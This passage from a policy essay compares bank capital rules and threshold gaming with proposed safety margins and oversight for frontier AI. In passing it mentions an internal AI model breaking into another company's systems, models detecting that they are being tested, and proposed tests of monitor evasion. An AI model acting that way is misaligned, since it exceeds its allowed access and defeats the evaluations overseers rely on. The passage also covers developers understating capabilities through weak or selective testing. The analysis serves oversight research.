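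The sevenfold figure is a reason to raise the requirement by one or two steps that the authority has set in advance, but no one can put it straight into the sizing rule. Seven years of ninefold annual growth in a single year would be almost five-million-fold growth, which is absurd.

The indicator also does not capture most of what happens after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic by publishing the company's loss curve and explaining the drawbacks of a loss-based limit. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used for OpenAI's models, with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

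| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models differ by 22 points but have almost the same loss, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also warned that such a limit would encourage labs to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

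The two indicators would thus have signaled different surges, almost two years apart, and an authority that watched only one indicator would have missed one of them. The Epoch index began rising faster in 2024, when reasoning models arrived and OpenAI's pretraining was barely improving. The loss curve turned in 2026.

Raw training compute would have been worse than either. According to Faisal, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, far fewer than outsiders had assumed, because better algorithms had contributed more to the models' capabilities.

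### Releases and time for evaluation

Outsiders can easily count model releases, but the count may fall when danger rises. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra during its autumn pause, and Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models at the end of November. Their release counts could therefore have suggested a calmer period, even though the lowest point on Anthropic's loss curve belongs to a model used only inside the company and OpenAI's chart includes an unreleased model ahead of those it sells. The count can also rise without much change in capability, because a developer can produce several releases from one pretrained model.

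The time a developer spends evaluating each model is closer to the real concern, because a company under pressure can cut weeks from it without changing its policy. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after reporting that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in the model. It is hard to judge whether that was fast, because developers don't publish comparable records of when they finished training, began each test and made the release decision. If they did, an authority could check whether they spend less time on evaluation when a rival is close.

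The interval should be getting longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Testers may learn less from three weeks of testing in late 2026 than they did from three weeks a year earlier. Amodei has proposed that, after training a model that advances the frontier, a lab wait a fixed minimum number of days before using it for AI research.

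It would also help to track how much of the work of developing new models AI does, and whether monitoring is improving, as Lorica suggests. Kaplan also proposes measuring how much AI speeds up AI research, along with an overall capability score and tests of whether models can evade their monitors. Measuring AI's contribution to AI research could give the earliest warning of a surge, since it concerns the cause of faster progress, but it depends on data that companies guard closely. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could speed up other developers. That fear is reasonable, so an authority has to see the figures confidentially.

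### A permanent margin for late warnings

OpenAI's loss curve turned in February, and the public learned about it in November. An authority with confidential access would have known sooner but would still have needed more than one new model to tell a lasting change from an unusual result.

Suppose growth in effective compute jumps from ninefold to 81-fold a year, and three months pass before anyone can confirm it. Effective compute grows threefold in that time. A developer that began with a margin of 5.2× has 1.7× left, which lasts about six weeks at the new pace. Installing safeguards takes three months, so the higher requirement comes too late to help unless the developer stops training.

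If it had begun with 15.6×, it would have 5.2× left, enough for four and a half months. The additional threefold distance serves the same purpose as a positive neutral rate. It is burdensome in calm periods because it amounts to another six months of ordinary progress, but a developer that is willing and able to stop at once could justify a smaller addition.

### A proposal for a sector-wide warning system

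*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes the most detailed system of this kind. It would cover models that developers use internally, because these are often the most capable and few rules apply to them. Companies, testers and researchers would report dangerous abilities and security breaches to a government coordinator, which would pass the reports to specialist groups with prepared responses. The system would also set buffers according to three measurements.

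The first, Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

**ECAR = C × A × R**

C is the model's effective training compute. A is its autonomy relative to the most autonomous system in the industry, and R is its reach relative to the most widely deployed one, both on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, a model with C at 100, A at 0.8 and R at 0.1 scores 8. If the company connects it to many more systems and R rises to 0.5, it scores 40. A completely isolated model would otherwise score zero, so Mehta sets a small minimum value of R for the most capable models.

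The second measurement, Cumulative Red-Team Hours, adds up the time experts have spent attacking the model. Each hour counts for more if the expert is independent and has good access. Mehta's provisional access weights run from 0.2 for someone who can only send prompts to 1 for full access to the model's internals. A thousand hours by fully independent outsiders who can only send prompts would count as 200. A thousand hours by the company's own staff, with full access and an assumed independence weight of 0.4, would count as 400. Hiring independent testers would therefore not be enough to make up for poor access.

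The third, the Alignment Robustness Score, measures how consistently a model follows its safety rules under attack and during long tasks. A high ECAR, few testing hours or a low robustness score would trigger stricter controls, such as more isolation, fewer tools, slower deployment or an independent audit.

The countercyclical part is a Capability Surge Index, which would track how fast total ECAR is rising across the most important labs, along with benchmark trends and any dangerous-capability thresholds that models cross. Like the credit gap, the index would be public but not binding, and the coordinator would have to explain its decision. Mehta would measure it over weeks or a few quarters, because the multi-year window used in banking would be much too slow.

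The index has a weakness similar to the credit trend's. A and R are measured relative to the industry's leading system, so the leader's autonomy score stays at 1 however autonomous that system becomes. If every lab doubled the autonomy of its models in the same year, none of their autonomy scores would change, and total ECAR would not reflect the increase. The benchmark trends would capture part of it. Mehta regards the moving scale as an advantage, but a fixed scale with room above today's leading system would be safer.

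Mehta's own list of seven failure modes includes procyclical incentives. If stricter buffers follow a milestone, labs may hurry to reach it first or conceal their progress. Mehta proposes raising requirements gradually and predictably, with strong audits and penalties for false reports. The list also warns that industry could capture the regulator, or the state could use the reporting system for surveillance and coercion. Compliance costs could entrench the largest labs, countries could adopt the rules unevenly, and strict rules could hold back useful work or drive it underground. Labs could also manipulate the measurements.

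Mehta also acknowledges that AI has no balance sheet to audit, no market price that continuously reflects a lab's risk, and no equivalent of a central bank to step in after the buffers fail. Mehta concedes that ratios and tiers could create false assurance under these conditions, and wants pilot exercises to test the measurements before anyone relies on them. Nobody has yet run those exercises, and the American agencies proposed as coordinators have no power to require reports. The idea of public, guided discretion is more convincing than any of the three formulas.

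### Who may lower the requirement

A national authority, rather than each bank, decides when to release the countercyclical buffer, and it does so for all banks at once. An AI requirement also needs to be set by someone other than the developer, since a developer that could lower its own requirement would do so when a rival came close. Pachocki's proposal doesn't specify who would adjudicate, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it needs a reasonable third party. They warn that a developer could manipulate perplexity. For example, a model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Someone with technical skill and access to the training data and methods has to check for such manipulation.

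A regulator with that access should make the decision. Until a regulator has the power to do so, developers could agree in advance to accept the judgement of an outside evaluator embedded in each company, and to publish any case in which they override it.

The requirement should fall only when progress has slowed. Better safeguards increase the developer's actual margin, which may let it resume training under the same requirement.

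A slowdown can be misleading, however, because the requirement may have caused it. Larsen and colleagues point out that researchers keep finding better algorithms while a limit stops the company from using them. Suppose algorithms alone improve threefold a year and a limit on new training runs holds for six months. The company can then raise effective compute 1.7× as soon as the limit ends, without extra hardware. Before lowering the requirement, the authority should estimate each developer's unused progress and count it as already applied. Larsen and colleagues would also restrict this build-up, but they think an imperfect limit would be better than none.

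For these reasons, an AI authority should reverse the timing used for banks, which get advance notice when a requirement rises but see cuts take effect immediately. The authority should apply an increase at once to training runs that haven't started, based on one credible indicator. It should lower the requirement in small steps, after at least two rounds of evaluation in which every main indicator showed slower progress, and publish its reasons.

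There is little case for an emergency release, since defenders against cyberattacks and others who urgently need a strong model can receive controlled access under the existing requirement. According to one study that the Basel Committee cites, banks may also take more risk in good times if they expect relief in bad ones. A developer that expected relief whenever it fell behind would likewise have less reason to keep a margin, so a rival's lead should never count as evidence for lowering it.

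## How firms game thresholds and what supervisors did about it

A requirement that rises during a race gives developers a stronger incentive to make their models look further from a capability threshold than they are. Banks have long had a similar incentive, because a bank that appears safer or smaller needs less capital. Gaming a threshold means lowering the requirement without lowering the risk behind it. Much of this gaming is legal, and outsiders often can't tell it from an honest mistake. Economists therefore look for errors that are largest where a bank gains most from them, a pattern honest mistakes should not follow.

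Banks have manipulated their measurements of risk, their balance sheets on the reporting date, the categories their assets fall into, and their own size.

### Loans that looked too safe

When a bank uses its own risk model under Basel II, the capital it needs for a corporate loan depends mainly on the model's estimate of how likely the borrower is to default within a year. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) used German loan records to check how accurate these estimates were.

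Like the study of German lending after Lehman's failure, this one used banks' gradual move to the new system. It compared different banks' estimates of the same company's risk in the same year, when only some of those estimates affected capital requirements. The estimates that did were 22–29% lower than those that didn't, which reduced the requirement by 12.5–17.5%.

The estimates were also too low compared with what happened later, especially for the borrowers that looked safest.

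| Estimated probability of default | Actual default rate compared with the estimate | Capital required per €100 of unsecured loans | Capital if the estimates had been right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Almost 10× | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5× | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7× | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2× | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Accurate estimates would have required another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more than the banks needed for these loans.

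Banks underestimated default probabilities most at the low end, where the capital formula is steepest and a lower estimate saves the most capital. Banks with less capital also gave lower estimates for the same company. Yet banks charged higher interest on the loans under the new system, which suggests that they knew about risks missing from their official estimates.

Behn and colleagues considered several innocent explanations for the low estimates. If several banks assess a company and the most optimistic one offers the best terms, that bank makes the loan and only its estimate enters the records. The recorded estimates would then be too low even if no bank had deliberately lowered its own, and Behn and colleagues can't rule this out. Supervisors may also have made banks keep to their approved models, so the banks couldn't correct them. But reported risk matched actual losses less well under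 the version of the rules that gave banks more freedom, which counts against this explanation.

The additional error was in new loans, where a supervisor had no earlier figure for comparison. Banks did not simply cut their old estimates when a loan moved to the new system. Behn and colleagues think that the rule changed banks' incentives and that the models then worked less well, but they do not accuse the banks of fraud.

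Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, found a similar bias in the United States. They compared the risk estimates that 15 banks reported between 2010 and 2013 for loans that several of them had made jointly. Banks with less capital reported lower probabilities of default for the same loan, by up to one percentage point. The link with capital remained after they allowed for lasting differences between banks, such as a tendency to always report less risk than other banks. It was strongest for large loans and for loans to private companies, about which outsiders know least.

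The size of the effect is less certain. By the 2014 draft's calculation, the bias could change a typical loan's risk-weighted assets by 33%, but Santos's slides for *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* give a maximum of 20%.

### Trading losses and the fifth exception

A bad loan can take years to default, but a trading desk learns every day whether it has made a loss. Banks report a figure called value at risk, which their trading losses should exceed on only one day in 100. A supervisor can count the days when losses exceed it, which are called exceptions. Up to four exceptions in a year bring no penalty. The bank's capital requirement for trading risk starts to rise at the fifth exception and is a third higher at the tenth.

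A bank that takes more risk should report a larger risk figure, so neither its risk-taking nor its capital should affect how many exceptions it has. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) tested this on 497 quarterly observations of large banks from 2002 to 2013. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, compared with an average of 0.54 per quarter. The link was stronger when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when supervisors most needed reliable figures.

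A crisis could also reduce a bank's capital while making an honestly built model inaccurate. To separate this explanation from gaming, Begley and colleagues compared banks on either side of the fifth exception. Those just past it had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as those just below. Model quality is unlikely to change that sharply between the fourth exception and the fifth, but the incentive to avoid another one does change. A bank past the threshold already faces much of the extra scrutiny that a bank below it is trying to avoid, so it has less to lose.

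Even with daily data, this check misses many banks that understate their risk. Over 250 trading days, a bank with a correct model should expect 2.5 exceptions, but it has about an 11% chance of having five or more and being penalised. A bank whose losses exceed its reported figure twice as often as they should can expect five exceptions, but it has a 44% chance of having four or fewer and avoiding the penalty. Both probabilities assume that each day's result is independent of the others.

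### The last day of the quarter

Lehman Brothers made its balance sheet look smaller at the end of each quarter with a transaction called Repo 105. In an ordinary repurchase agreement, or repo, a bank sells securities for cash and promises to buy them back a few days later. This is in effect a loan, so the securities stay on the bank's balance sheet. Lehman handed over securities worth at least 105% of the cash it received, which let it record the deal as a sale under its reading of an accounting rule. It used the cash to pay off other debts before the quarter ended, then borrowed again a few days later to buy the securities back.

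Anton Valukas, the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, reported in 2010 that Lehman had removed about $50 billion from its balance sheet this way at the end of its second quarter of 2008. Otherwise, its published net leverage ratio would have been 13.9 instead of 12.1. In 2011 American accounting standard-setters dropped the test Lehman had relied on. That ended the accounting trick, but a bank can still shrink its balance sheet for a few days by actually doing less business.

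*Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024) measures how much this happens because of one rule. Under this rule, the world's most systemically important banks must hold extra capital based on a score that supervisors calculate from year-end data. Scores fall into bands, and moving up a band raises a bank's capital requirement by between 0.5% and 1% of its risk-weighted assets.

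Business also slows at year-end because of the holidays, and several other rules use figures from the same date. The researchers therefore used data on 70 banks from 2010 to 2022 to compare banks near the edge of a band with banks further away, before and after the rule took effect in 2016. The two groups had behaved similarly before, but afterwards the banks near an edge cut their derivatives significantly more at year-end. The rule accounted for about half of the total year-end decline, or roughly €30 trillion in the face value of contracts. Derivatives make up less than 7% of a bank's score, so even a weak incentive had a large effect. The evidence for repos was weaker.

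This changes which banks have to hold more capital. Naylor and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 13 banks had lower requirements between 2014 and 2020 because of their year-end figures, and that three of them stayed off the list. The ECB (2023) adds that a sudden withdrawal can amplify any shock that hits markets on the same date.

Averaging the figures over the whole period is the natural remedy, and some evidence suggests that it works. Banks in the European Union, which could use quarter-end figures for the leverage ratio, withdrew from repo markets at quarter-end significantly more than banks in countries that required daily averages. In 2019 the Basel Committee told banks to disclose daily averages for repos and similar transactions as well. The Basel Committee (2024) later proposed averages for the systemic importance score too.

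Three industry associations, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, replied that the proposal lacked robust evidence of window dressing. The Federal Reserve nevertheless proposed averages for American banks in the Federal Register in March 2026. Its proposal would use averages of daily figures for derivatives and other items that a bank can easily adjust, and of monthly ones where daily reporting would be expensive or add little. The industry group SIFMA's *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rule* asks for monthly figures for derivatives too, because banks regularly cancel offsetting contracts and daily figures would include contracts that build up temporarily between cancellations. This is a fair point about accuracy, but averaging monthly figures would also leave twelve known dates a year on which a bank could shrink its positions. The Federal Reserve was still preparing its final rule on December 1, 2026, according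 to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

### Assets in a cheaper category

Basel I put assets into a few broad categories and gave almost every corporate loan the same risk weight. A bank could replace a safe borrower with a risky one, charge more interest, and hold the same capital. Basel II's internal models were supposed to fix this, but they also gave banks the discretion that Behn and colleagues studied.

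The most costly example of category gaming came before the financial crisis. Banks moved loans and securities into separate companies called conduits, which paid for them by issuing short-term debt. The banks promised to provide the money if investors stopped buying that debt. *Securitization without Risk Transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) found that banks had set up conduits with $1.3 trillion of assets. For many of these promises, American rules required only a tenth of the capital that banks would have needed to hold the assets directly, or 80 cents instead of $8 for every $100 of loans. Investors pulled out in August 2007, and the banks bore most of the losses.

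The Basel Committee raised the capital charge for such promises in 2009, and new American accounting rules soon brought many conduits back onto their sponsors' balance sheets. The market for this debt shrank a great deal, but investors had already lost interest in it, so it is hard to know how much of the decline the rules caused.

### Staying just under a size limit

In 2010 Congress set stricter standards for American banks with at least $50 billion in assets. New York Community Bancorp had about $49 billion at the end of both 2016 and 2017, and it openly managed its growth to stay below the threshold. This was legal, and arguably the law worked as intended, since a bank that stays smaller does less damage if it fails. A bank games the threshold when it shrinks only while it is being measured or moves the same risk somewhere it isn't measured.

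A size threshold can also lead a firm to delay preparing for the requirements above it. Congress raised the main threshold to $250 billion in 2018, with some requirements starting at $100 billion. New York Community then grew quickly by buying other banks and passed $100 billion in 2023. In January 2024 it cut its dividend by about 70%, partly to build the capital its new category required, and its share price collapsed. Loan losses contributed to the fall, but a bank that had prepared gradually would have had less to do at once.

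The systemic importance score has similar thresholds, and the Federal Reserve has observed that banks' scores tend to cluster just below them, especially at year-end. A bank with a score of 729 now needs extra capital equal to 3.5% of its risk-weighted assets, while one with 730 needs 4%. For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, that point adds $5 billion to the capital it must hold. The proposal in the Federal Register would make the bands a fifth as wide, so the same point would raise the requirement from 3.7% to 3.8%, or by $1 billion. The bank would still gain from staying at 729, but much less.

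Banks also hope that regulators will index the dollar thresholds for harsher rules to economic growth, according to *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman* (Bautzer, 2026). EconoTimes reports that the Federal Reserve is considering adjustments every five years. Indexing would keep the thresholds from gradually catching smaller banks than Congress intended, but it would not reduce the incentive to stay just below them.

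### Checks on banks' own models

Supervisors responded to understated risk partly by examining banks' risk models more closely. In 2017 the ECB began a review with more than 200 on-site examinations and around 100 staff. On finishing in 2021, the ECB reported that the review had raised risk-weighted assets under the models it investigated by about 12%, or €275 billion. The correction was substantial, but it took years of work by a supervisor that could compel banks to cooperate.

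A method that takes less work is to give every bank the same hypothetical portfolio and compare their risk estimates. Britain's financial regulator did this in 2012 and found consistent differences between banks. In a similar exercise the following year, the Basel Committee calculated that such differences could move a bank's capital ratio by as much as two percentage points in either direction from a 10% benchmark. The comparison identifies outliers, but an outlier might be the only bank that estimated the risk correctly. It also misses mistakes that every bank makes, and Plosser and Santos warn that banks may start to report whatever they expect the others to report.

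The output floor limits how far a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own model, whether or not the model is accurate. Once fully in force, it requires risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of what the standard method would produce. If the standard method gives 100 and the bank's model gives 50, the bank must use 72.5, and lowering the model's result to 40 would make no difference. A bank whose model gives 90 can still reduce its requirement by lowering its estimates, until it reaches the floor. According to the Basel Committee, the floor was in effect in around 80% of its member jurisdictions by October 2025. Many are phasing it in over several years, so it is too early to judge the results.

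The leverage ratio goes further and ignores risk weights, so a bank can't lower its capital requirement by underestimating defaults. Lehman's case shows that a bank can still manipulate the ratio by shrinking its balance sheet on the reporting date. The ratio also makes safe assets relatively expensive to hold, which is one reason American regulators loosened their version in 2025.

A backstop can also make a buffer harder to use. Suppose a bank has total assets of 1,000 and risk-weighted assets of 400. It must hold higher-quality capital worth at least 6% of its risk-weighted assets, or 24, and a 2.5% buffer adds 10, for a total of 34. The leverage ratio requires 3% of total assets, or 30. If the bank holds exactly 34, it can lose only about 4 before it reaches the leverage minimum, so it can't use the other 6 of its buffer without breaching that minimum. The Basel Committee acknowledges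 that this may limit the buffers available to some banks.

Supervisors can also use their judgement to raise a bank's capital requirement, which is harder to game because the bank doesn't know exactly where the line is. But someone has to suspect a problem and be willing to act on it. Behn and colleagues suggest that German supervisors might have missed the understated defaults partly because they were checking hundreds of models one at a time and could not see the interest rates that might have revealed the problem. Behn and colleagues also doubt that supervisors could fix this by writing the models themselves, since banks would adapt to those as well.

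### Weak tests and early versions

An AI developer can understate a model's dangerous abilities by not trying hard enough to draw them out. In its October 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. The company volunteered this and changed its procedures, so it looks like an honest error. No public evidence shows a developer deliberately weakening a test for a dangerous ability, but nobody has been able to check for the pattern that exposed the banks. That would require comparing developers' tests with outsiders' tests of the same models, both when rivals were close and when they were not.

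AI companies have reported measurements selectively when a high score helped them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private versions of its models on a popular public leaderboard before launching Llama 4. A company could likewise test a model for a dangerous capability many times and report only the lowest score. If the model succeeds at a dangerous task 40% of the time on average, and results typically vary by 5 percentage points between runs, the lowest of ten runs will be around 32%. Publishing only that run would understate the model's capability, even though the result was genuine.

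Measurement also becomes less reliable when models can detect they are being tested, which the International AI Safety Report 2026 describes as increasingly common.

The nearest AI equivalent of window dressing is testing a model before its final improvements. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI often ran safety tests on earlier versions of its models rather than the versions it released. OpenAI replied that the versions were essentially identical. That may be true, and developers have a good practical reason to start testing before training ends. But outsiders can't tell whether the last few weeks of training mattered unless someone repeats the tests on the final version.

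### Labels, internal use and compute limits

Some policies and customs apply only to certain kinds of model, so a model's label affects which ones apply. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without the safety report that usually accompanies its major models, saying it was not a frontier model. This was plausible, since the company already had more capable models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model in March 2025 and published its safety documentation about three weeks later. Google said it had tested the model before release, so the label seems to have delayed the documentation, but not necessarily the testing.

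A developer could stretch this reasoning by declaring each new version too similar to the last to need a full evaluation. Suppose it considers any increase in effective compute below 1.5× too small to matter. Four successive increases of 1.4× would multiply effective compute by 3.8 without triggering a full evaluation. The developer can prevent this by comparing every version with the last one it fully evaluated, as Anthropic did when it measured fourfold increases from its previous round of tests.

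Keeping a model inside the company is harder to classify. Google DeepMind's framework provides for an assessment before a frontier model's first external release, so a model that stays internal might never trigger it. Yet internal models can be more capable than public ones, and an internal OpenAI model broke into another company's systems. Developers also keep models internal out of caution, as Anthropic did when it paused general releases in November 2026. There is no public evidence that a developer has kept a model internal to escape a test, but a rule that applies only at release would reward developers for doing so.

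Stelling and colleagues note that California's law requires large developers to publish frameworks that cover internal deployment, and that developers can be fined up to $1 million for breaking their own frameworks. A fine of that size would barely affect a leading developer. Stelling and colleagues also find it legally unclear what would count as a violation.

Training compute serves as a measure of size in AI regulation, much as total assets do in banking. California's definition of a frontier model starts at 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 releases reportedly stayed under that figure, though nothing suggests that the company was aiming to. A fixed dollar threshold in banking covers more firms as the economy grows, but a fixed compute threshold covers fewer dangerous models as algorithms improve, so indexing would have to lower the compute threshold over time.

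### Which remedies AI can borrow

Some of the bank remedies need only access to the models, while others need a record of losses or a supervisor with real powers.

| Bank remedy | A version for AI | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Averages over the period | Tests on unannounced dates, covering every advanced model in use | Access for outside testers |
| Common portfolios | Several teams test the same model with the same time and tools | Access and an agreed budget |
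| Counting exceptions | Comparing forecasts of ability with later findings | Many years of results |
| Leverage ratio | A limit on growth since the last full evaluation | A shared measure of growth |
| Output floor | A limit on how much a developer's own tests can reduce its requirement | A standard estimate of the risk |
| Add-ons by judgement | A larger required margin where the tests look weak | An authority that can impose it |

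The first remedy relies on averages, which suit banks because a bank's usual size is a fair guide to the damage its failure would do. It needs to change for AI, where the most dangerous model matters more than the typical one. If a developer's four internal models are below a threshold by factors of 6, 5, 5 and 2, their average margin is 4.5×, but the developer has to act on the 2× margin.

Testing by several teams would also give the first real estimates of how much ability developers' own tests miss. If an outside team gets as much out of a model as the developer would expect from one with twice the effective compute, the developer's allowance for missed ability should be a factor of at least 2. That would raise a required margin from 5.2× to at least 10.4×, so a developer that tests lazily would need a larger margin. The outside team would have to test the model before seeing the developer's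 results, or it might adjust its own results towards them, as banks may adjust theirs towards each other's.

Counting exceptions works much less well for AI developers than for banks. A bank produces about 250 results a year, and its supervisor still misses many bad models. A developer that evaluates twice a year produces ten results in five years. Suppose it claims that its margins are large enough in 90% of rounds, but the true figure is 80%. If an authority intervenes after three failures in ten rounds, it has only a 32% chance of catching this developer, and a 7% chance of wrongly penalising one whose claim is correct. Developers should still keep the record, since a single large error can reveal a bad method, but for years it will be too short to distinguish gaming from bad luck.

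An unweighted backstop is feasible, though crude. An authority could prohibit a developer from training a model with more than, say, three times the effective compute of its last fully evaluated model, whatever its tests for dangerous abilities find. A developer could not relax that limit by testing weakly. But it could look for techniques that add a lot of ability and little measured effective compute, much as a bank under a leverage ratio can choose riskier assets. Developers also already disagree about whether pretraining loss would be a fair shared measure.

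The limit could also interfere with a graduated policy. If a developer with a margin of 5.2× trained a model three times as large, its margin would fall to 1.7×, the level at which the illustrative ladder prohibits further training. A backstop of 3× would therefore leave the ladder's steps usable. If the authority set the backstop at 1.5×, the developer would have to stop at a margin of about 3.5×, long before the strictest steps applied.

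The output floor is the hardest of these remedies to apply to AI. It keeps a bank's own estimate of its risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of a standard estimate, and supervisors could check both estimates against decades of data on defaults. AI has no standard estimate of risk and no comparable record of failures. A percentage floor could still limit gaming, but nobody could say whether it left enough margin.

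Add-ons set by judgement need less data because a reviewer can require a larger margin after seeing that a test was careless. Few companies seem to have anyone in a position to do this. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of twelve developers a score of zero for internal audit, and found that only Anthropic documented a role similar to an executive risk officer. An outside authority would have to do the reviewing instead, and it would need the right to see failed and unpublished test runs as well as those a developer chose to report.

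## Applying the same margin to all competitors

A developer that keeps a strict safety margin can lose customers and researchers to a rival that keeps none. But if every leading developer must wait six weeks before a large training run, each keeps its place relative to the others. Bank supervisors began to look for a common capital requirement in the 1980s because banks and politicians in strict countries feared losing business to countries with laxer rules.

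### The bargain behind Basel I

In August 1982 Mexico announced that it could no longer make its foreign debt payments. Large American banks had lent heavily in Latin America and had little capital to absorb the losses. When Congress approved more money for the International Monetary Fund the following year, it also told American regulators to raise banks' capital and to press other countries to do the same.

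American banks did not want to face higher requirements alone. They worried most about Japanese banks, which often reported capital of only 2% or 3% of their assets, while American regulators required about 6% from 1985. If shareholders expect a return of 15% and borrowed money costs 8%, funding a loan of 100 costs a bank 8.42 a year with capital of 6 and 8.21 with capital of 3. That difference, about a fifth of a percentage point, was enough to win business from large companies, which could easily compare banks.

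The Basel Committee discussed a common standard from 1984, but its members could not agree on what counted as capital. The American regulators then turned to the Bank of England, and the two sides announced a joint proposal in January 1987. New York and London were the two main centres of international banking, so banks from other countries had reason to fear they would have to meet the Anglo-American standard to expand there. Japan reached an agreement with the two countries later that year. The Committee published its standard in July 1988 and gave banks until the end of 1992 to comply.

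Japan obtained an important concession in the accord, which let banks count 45% of their unrealised gains on shares as capital. Japanese banks owned large amounts of company shares that had risen far above their purchase price. The example below shows a bank with risk-weighted assets of 1,000 and shares bought for 40.

| | Before the stock market fell | After share prices halved |
|---|---|---|
| Core capital | 45 | 45 |
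| Market value of the shares | 120 | 60 |
| Unrealised gain | 80 | 20 |
| Amount that counts as capital | 36 | 9 |
| Capital ratio | 8.1% | 5.4% |

The Japanese stock market peaked at the end of 1989 and had lost more than half its value by the summer of 1992. *The International Transmission of Financial Shocks* (Peek and Rosengren, 1997) found that Japanese banks then cut their lending in the United States, especially where their capital was low. Japan's government was slow to make banks recognise bad loans, and in 1998 it let them value shares at their purchase price. Japanese banks could therefore meet the same 8% capital requirement as their competitors even though their capital was much weaker.

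The accord still did some good. The average capital ratio of large banks in the Group of Ten rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996, though other pressures probably contributed. A common margin for AI would likewise depend on a common definition, and negotiators may weaken that definition to get a reluctant party to sign, as they did with the Japanese concession.

### Reciprocity

A country that raises its countercyclical buffer has a similar problem, because it can apply the increase to its own banks and to local subsidiaries of foreign banks, but not to foreign banks that lend through branches or from abroad. *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) studied British capital requirements from 1998 to 2007. When the regulator tightened them, the affected banks cut lending, but foreign branches lent more and offset about a third of the effect.

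Basel III deals with this through reciprocity, under which other jurisdictions apply one authority's buffer to their own banks' lending there. Each bank's buffer rate is an average of the rates in the countries where it lends to households and companies, weighted by the risk-weighted size of those loans. Suppose a foreign bank has 300 of its loans in country A and 700 at home, where the rate is zero. If A sets a rate of 2%, the bank's average rate is

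**(300 × 2% + 700 × 0%) / 1,000 = 0.6%**

which comes to 6 on total loans of 1,000. A local bank with 300 of the same loans also needs 6, so neither gains an advantage in A.

| Rate in country A | Buffer for a local bank lending 300 | Foreign bank without reciprocity | Foreign bank with reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2% | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 3% | 9 | 0 | 7.5 |

In the last row, reciprocity is incomplete because Basel III requires other authorities to match a rate only up to 2.5% and lets them choose whether to match anything above that.

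An AI version would have to use the strictest country's margin instead of a weighted average. A bank's loans in country A mainly expose it to losses in country A, so a supervisor can attach a separate charge to them. A developer usually sells the same model everywhere, and someone who misuses it in one country can harm people in another. If one country requires a margin of 15.6× and another accepts 5.2×, a developer selling in both should have to keep 15.6×. It might leave the stricter country, which is more likely if that country provides 3% of its revenue than if it provides 30%. Reciprocity among several large markets would make leaving much more expensive.

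### Checking whether countries apply the rules

The Basel Committee's decisions have no legal force, so members have to put them into national law. For a long time, members had little way of knowing how faithfully others had done this. In 2012 the Committee began sending teams of experts from other jurisdictions to compare each member's rules with the agreed standard. It publishes their reports with one of four grades, from "compliant" to "non-compliant".

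Some members correct their rules because of the reviews, often before the report comes out, but the reviews aren't binding. In December 2014 the Committee graded the European Union's capital rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest grade, partly because the EU exempted banks from a capital charge on many derivatives with companies, pension funds and governments. The EU kept the exemption when it rewrote its rules a decade later.

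Members have also been slow to apply the rules. In 2017 they agreed on the last part of Basel III and planned to apply it from January 2022, then allowed an extra year because of the pandemic. The EU applied most of it in 2025 but postponed the part on trading risk to 2027, and the United States had not completed its version by late 2026. Each member could cite delays elsewhere as a reason to wait, as Britain did.

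A good grade is also weak evidence of how well a country regulates banks outside the agreement. The standards apply to internationally active banks, and the Committee graded American capital rules "largely compliant" in 2014. In 2019 American regulators loosened the liquidity rules for banks of Silicon Valley Bank's size. A review of written rules also can't show whether a supervisor will act on the problems it finds.

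AI has no official reviews of this kind. The scores Stelling and colleagues gave twelve companies' frameworks are perhaps the closest equivalent, though they too measure written promises. A better review would also compare what several developers did after similar test results.

### The proposals of late 2026

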